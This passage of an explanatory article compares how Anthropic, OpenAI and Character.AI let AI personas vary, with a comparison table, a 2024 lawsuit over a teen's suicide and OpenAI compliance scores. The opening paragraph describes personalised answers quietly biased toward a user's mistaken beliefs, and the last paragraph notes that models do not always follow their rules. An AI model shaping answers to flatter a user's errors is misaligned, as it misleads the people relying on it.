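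The new advice on context has a similar drawback, because it makes personalisation harder to notice. In Mowshowitz's account, the model should work information about the user into its answer silently or naturally where possible. That should reduce irritating remarks about the user's job or health, which lowered many models' scores in the memory experiments. But the user who is convinced that antibiotics cure colds would be more likely to spot a biased answer if the assistant mentioned that it was drawing on their past conversations.

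Character.AI takes the opposite approach and offers a library of characters, most of them written by users. A character can be a wizard, a historical figure or a sarcastic friend, and its author can give it any belief the company's content rules allow. The company displays a notice in its chats that the characters are not real people and that users should treat what they say as fiction. It adds another warning to characters that users have labelled as therapists or doctors. In October 2025, it announced that it would end open-ended chats for people under 18.

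| Company | May vary between users | Meant to stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Name, tone, bluntness, role-play, one-sided argument on request | Underlying values, honesty in sincere statements, admitting to being an AI |
| OpenAI | Style, tone, use of the user's history, defaults the user is allowed to change | Safety boundaries, who may override which rules |
| Character.AI | Personality, values, stated beliefs | Content rules, notices that the characters are fictional, age limits |

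The main difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI want a sincere question to get a true answer whatever the persona, while Character.AI relies on telling users not to take the answers as true. That warning may be enough for a conversation with a fictional wizard, but it is weaker protection for someone who has talked to a character for months and begun to confide in it. In 2024 the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had died by suicide sued Character.AI, alleging that his attachment to one of its characters had contributed to his death. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. The settlement doesn't establish whether the attachment contributed to his death, and a single case can't show whether young people who use such characters come to more harm than similar young people who don't.

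Models don't always follow these rules. In OpenAI's compliance tests, the newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%, slightly below GPT-5 Thinking. These scores measure the default assistant's compliance with the whole Spec. They would be far more useful for judging personas if OpenAI repeated the tests under each preset personality and reported separately how often changing the personality changed a factual answer.
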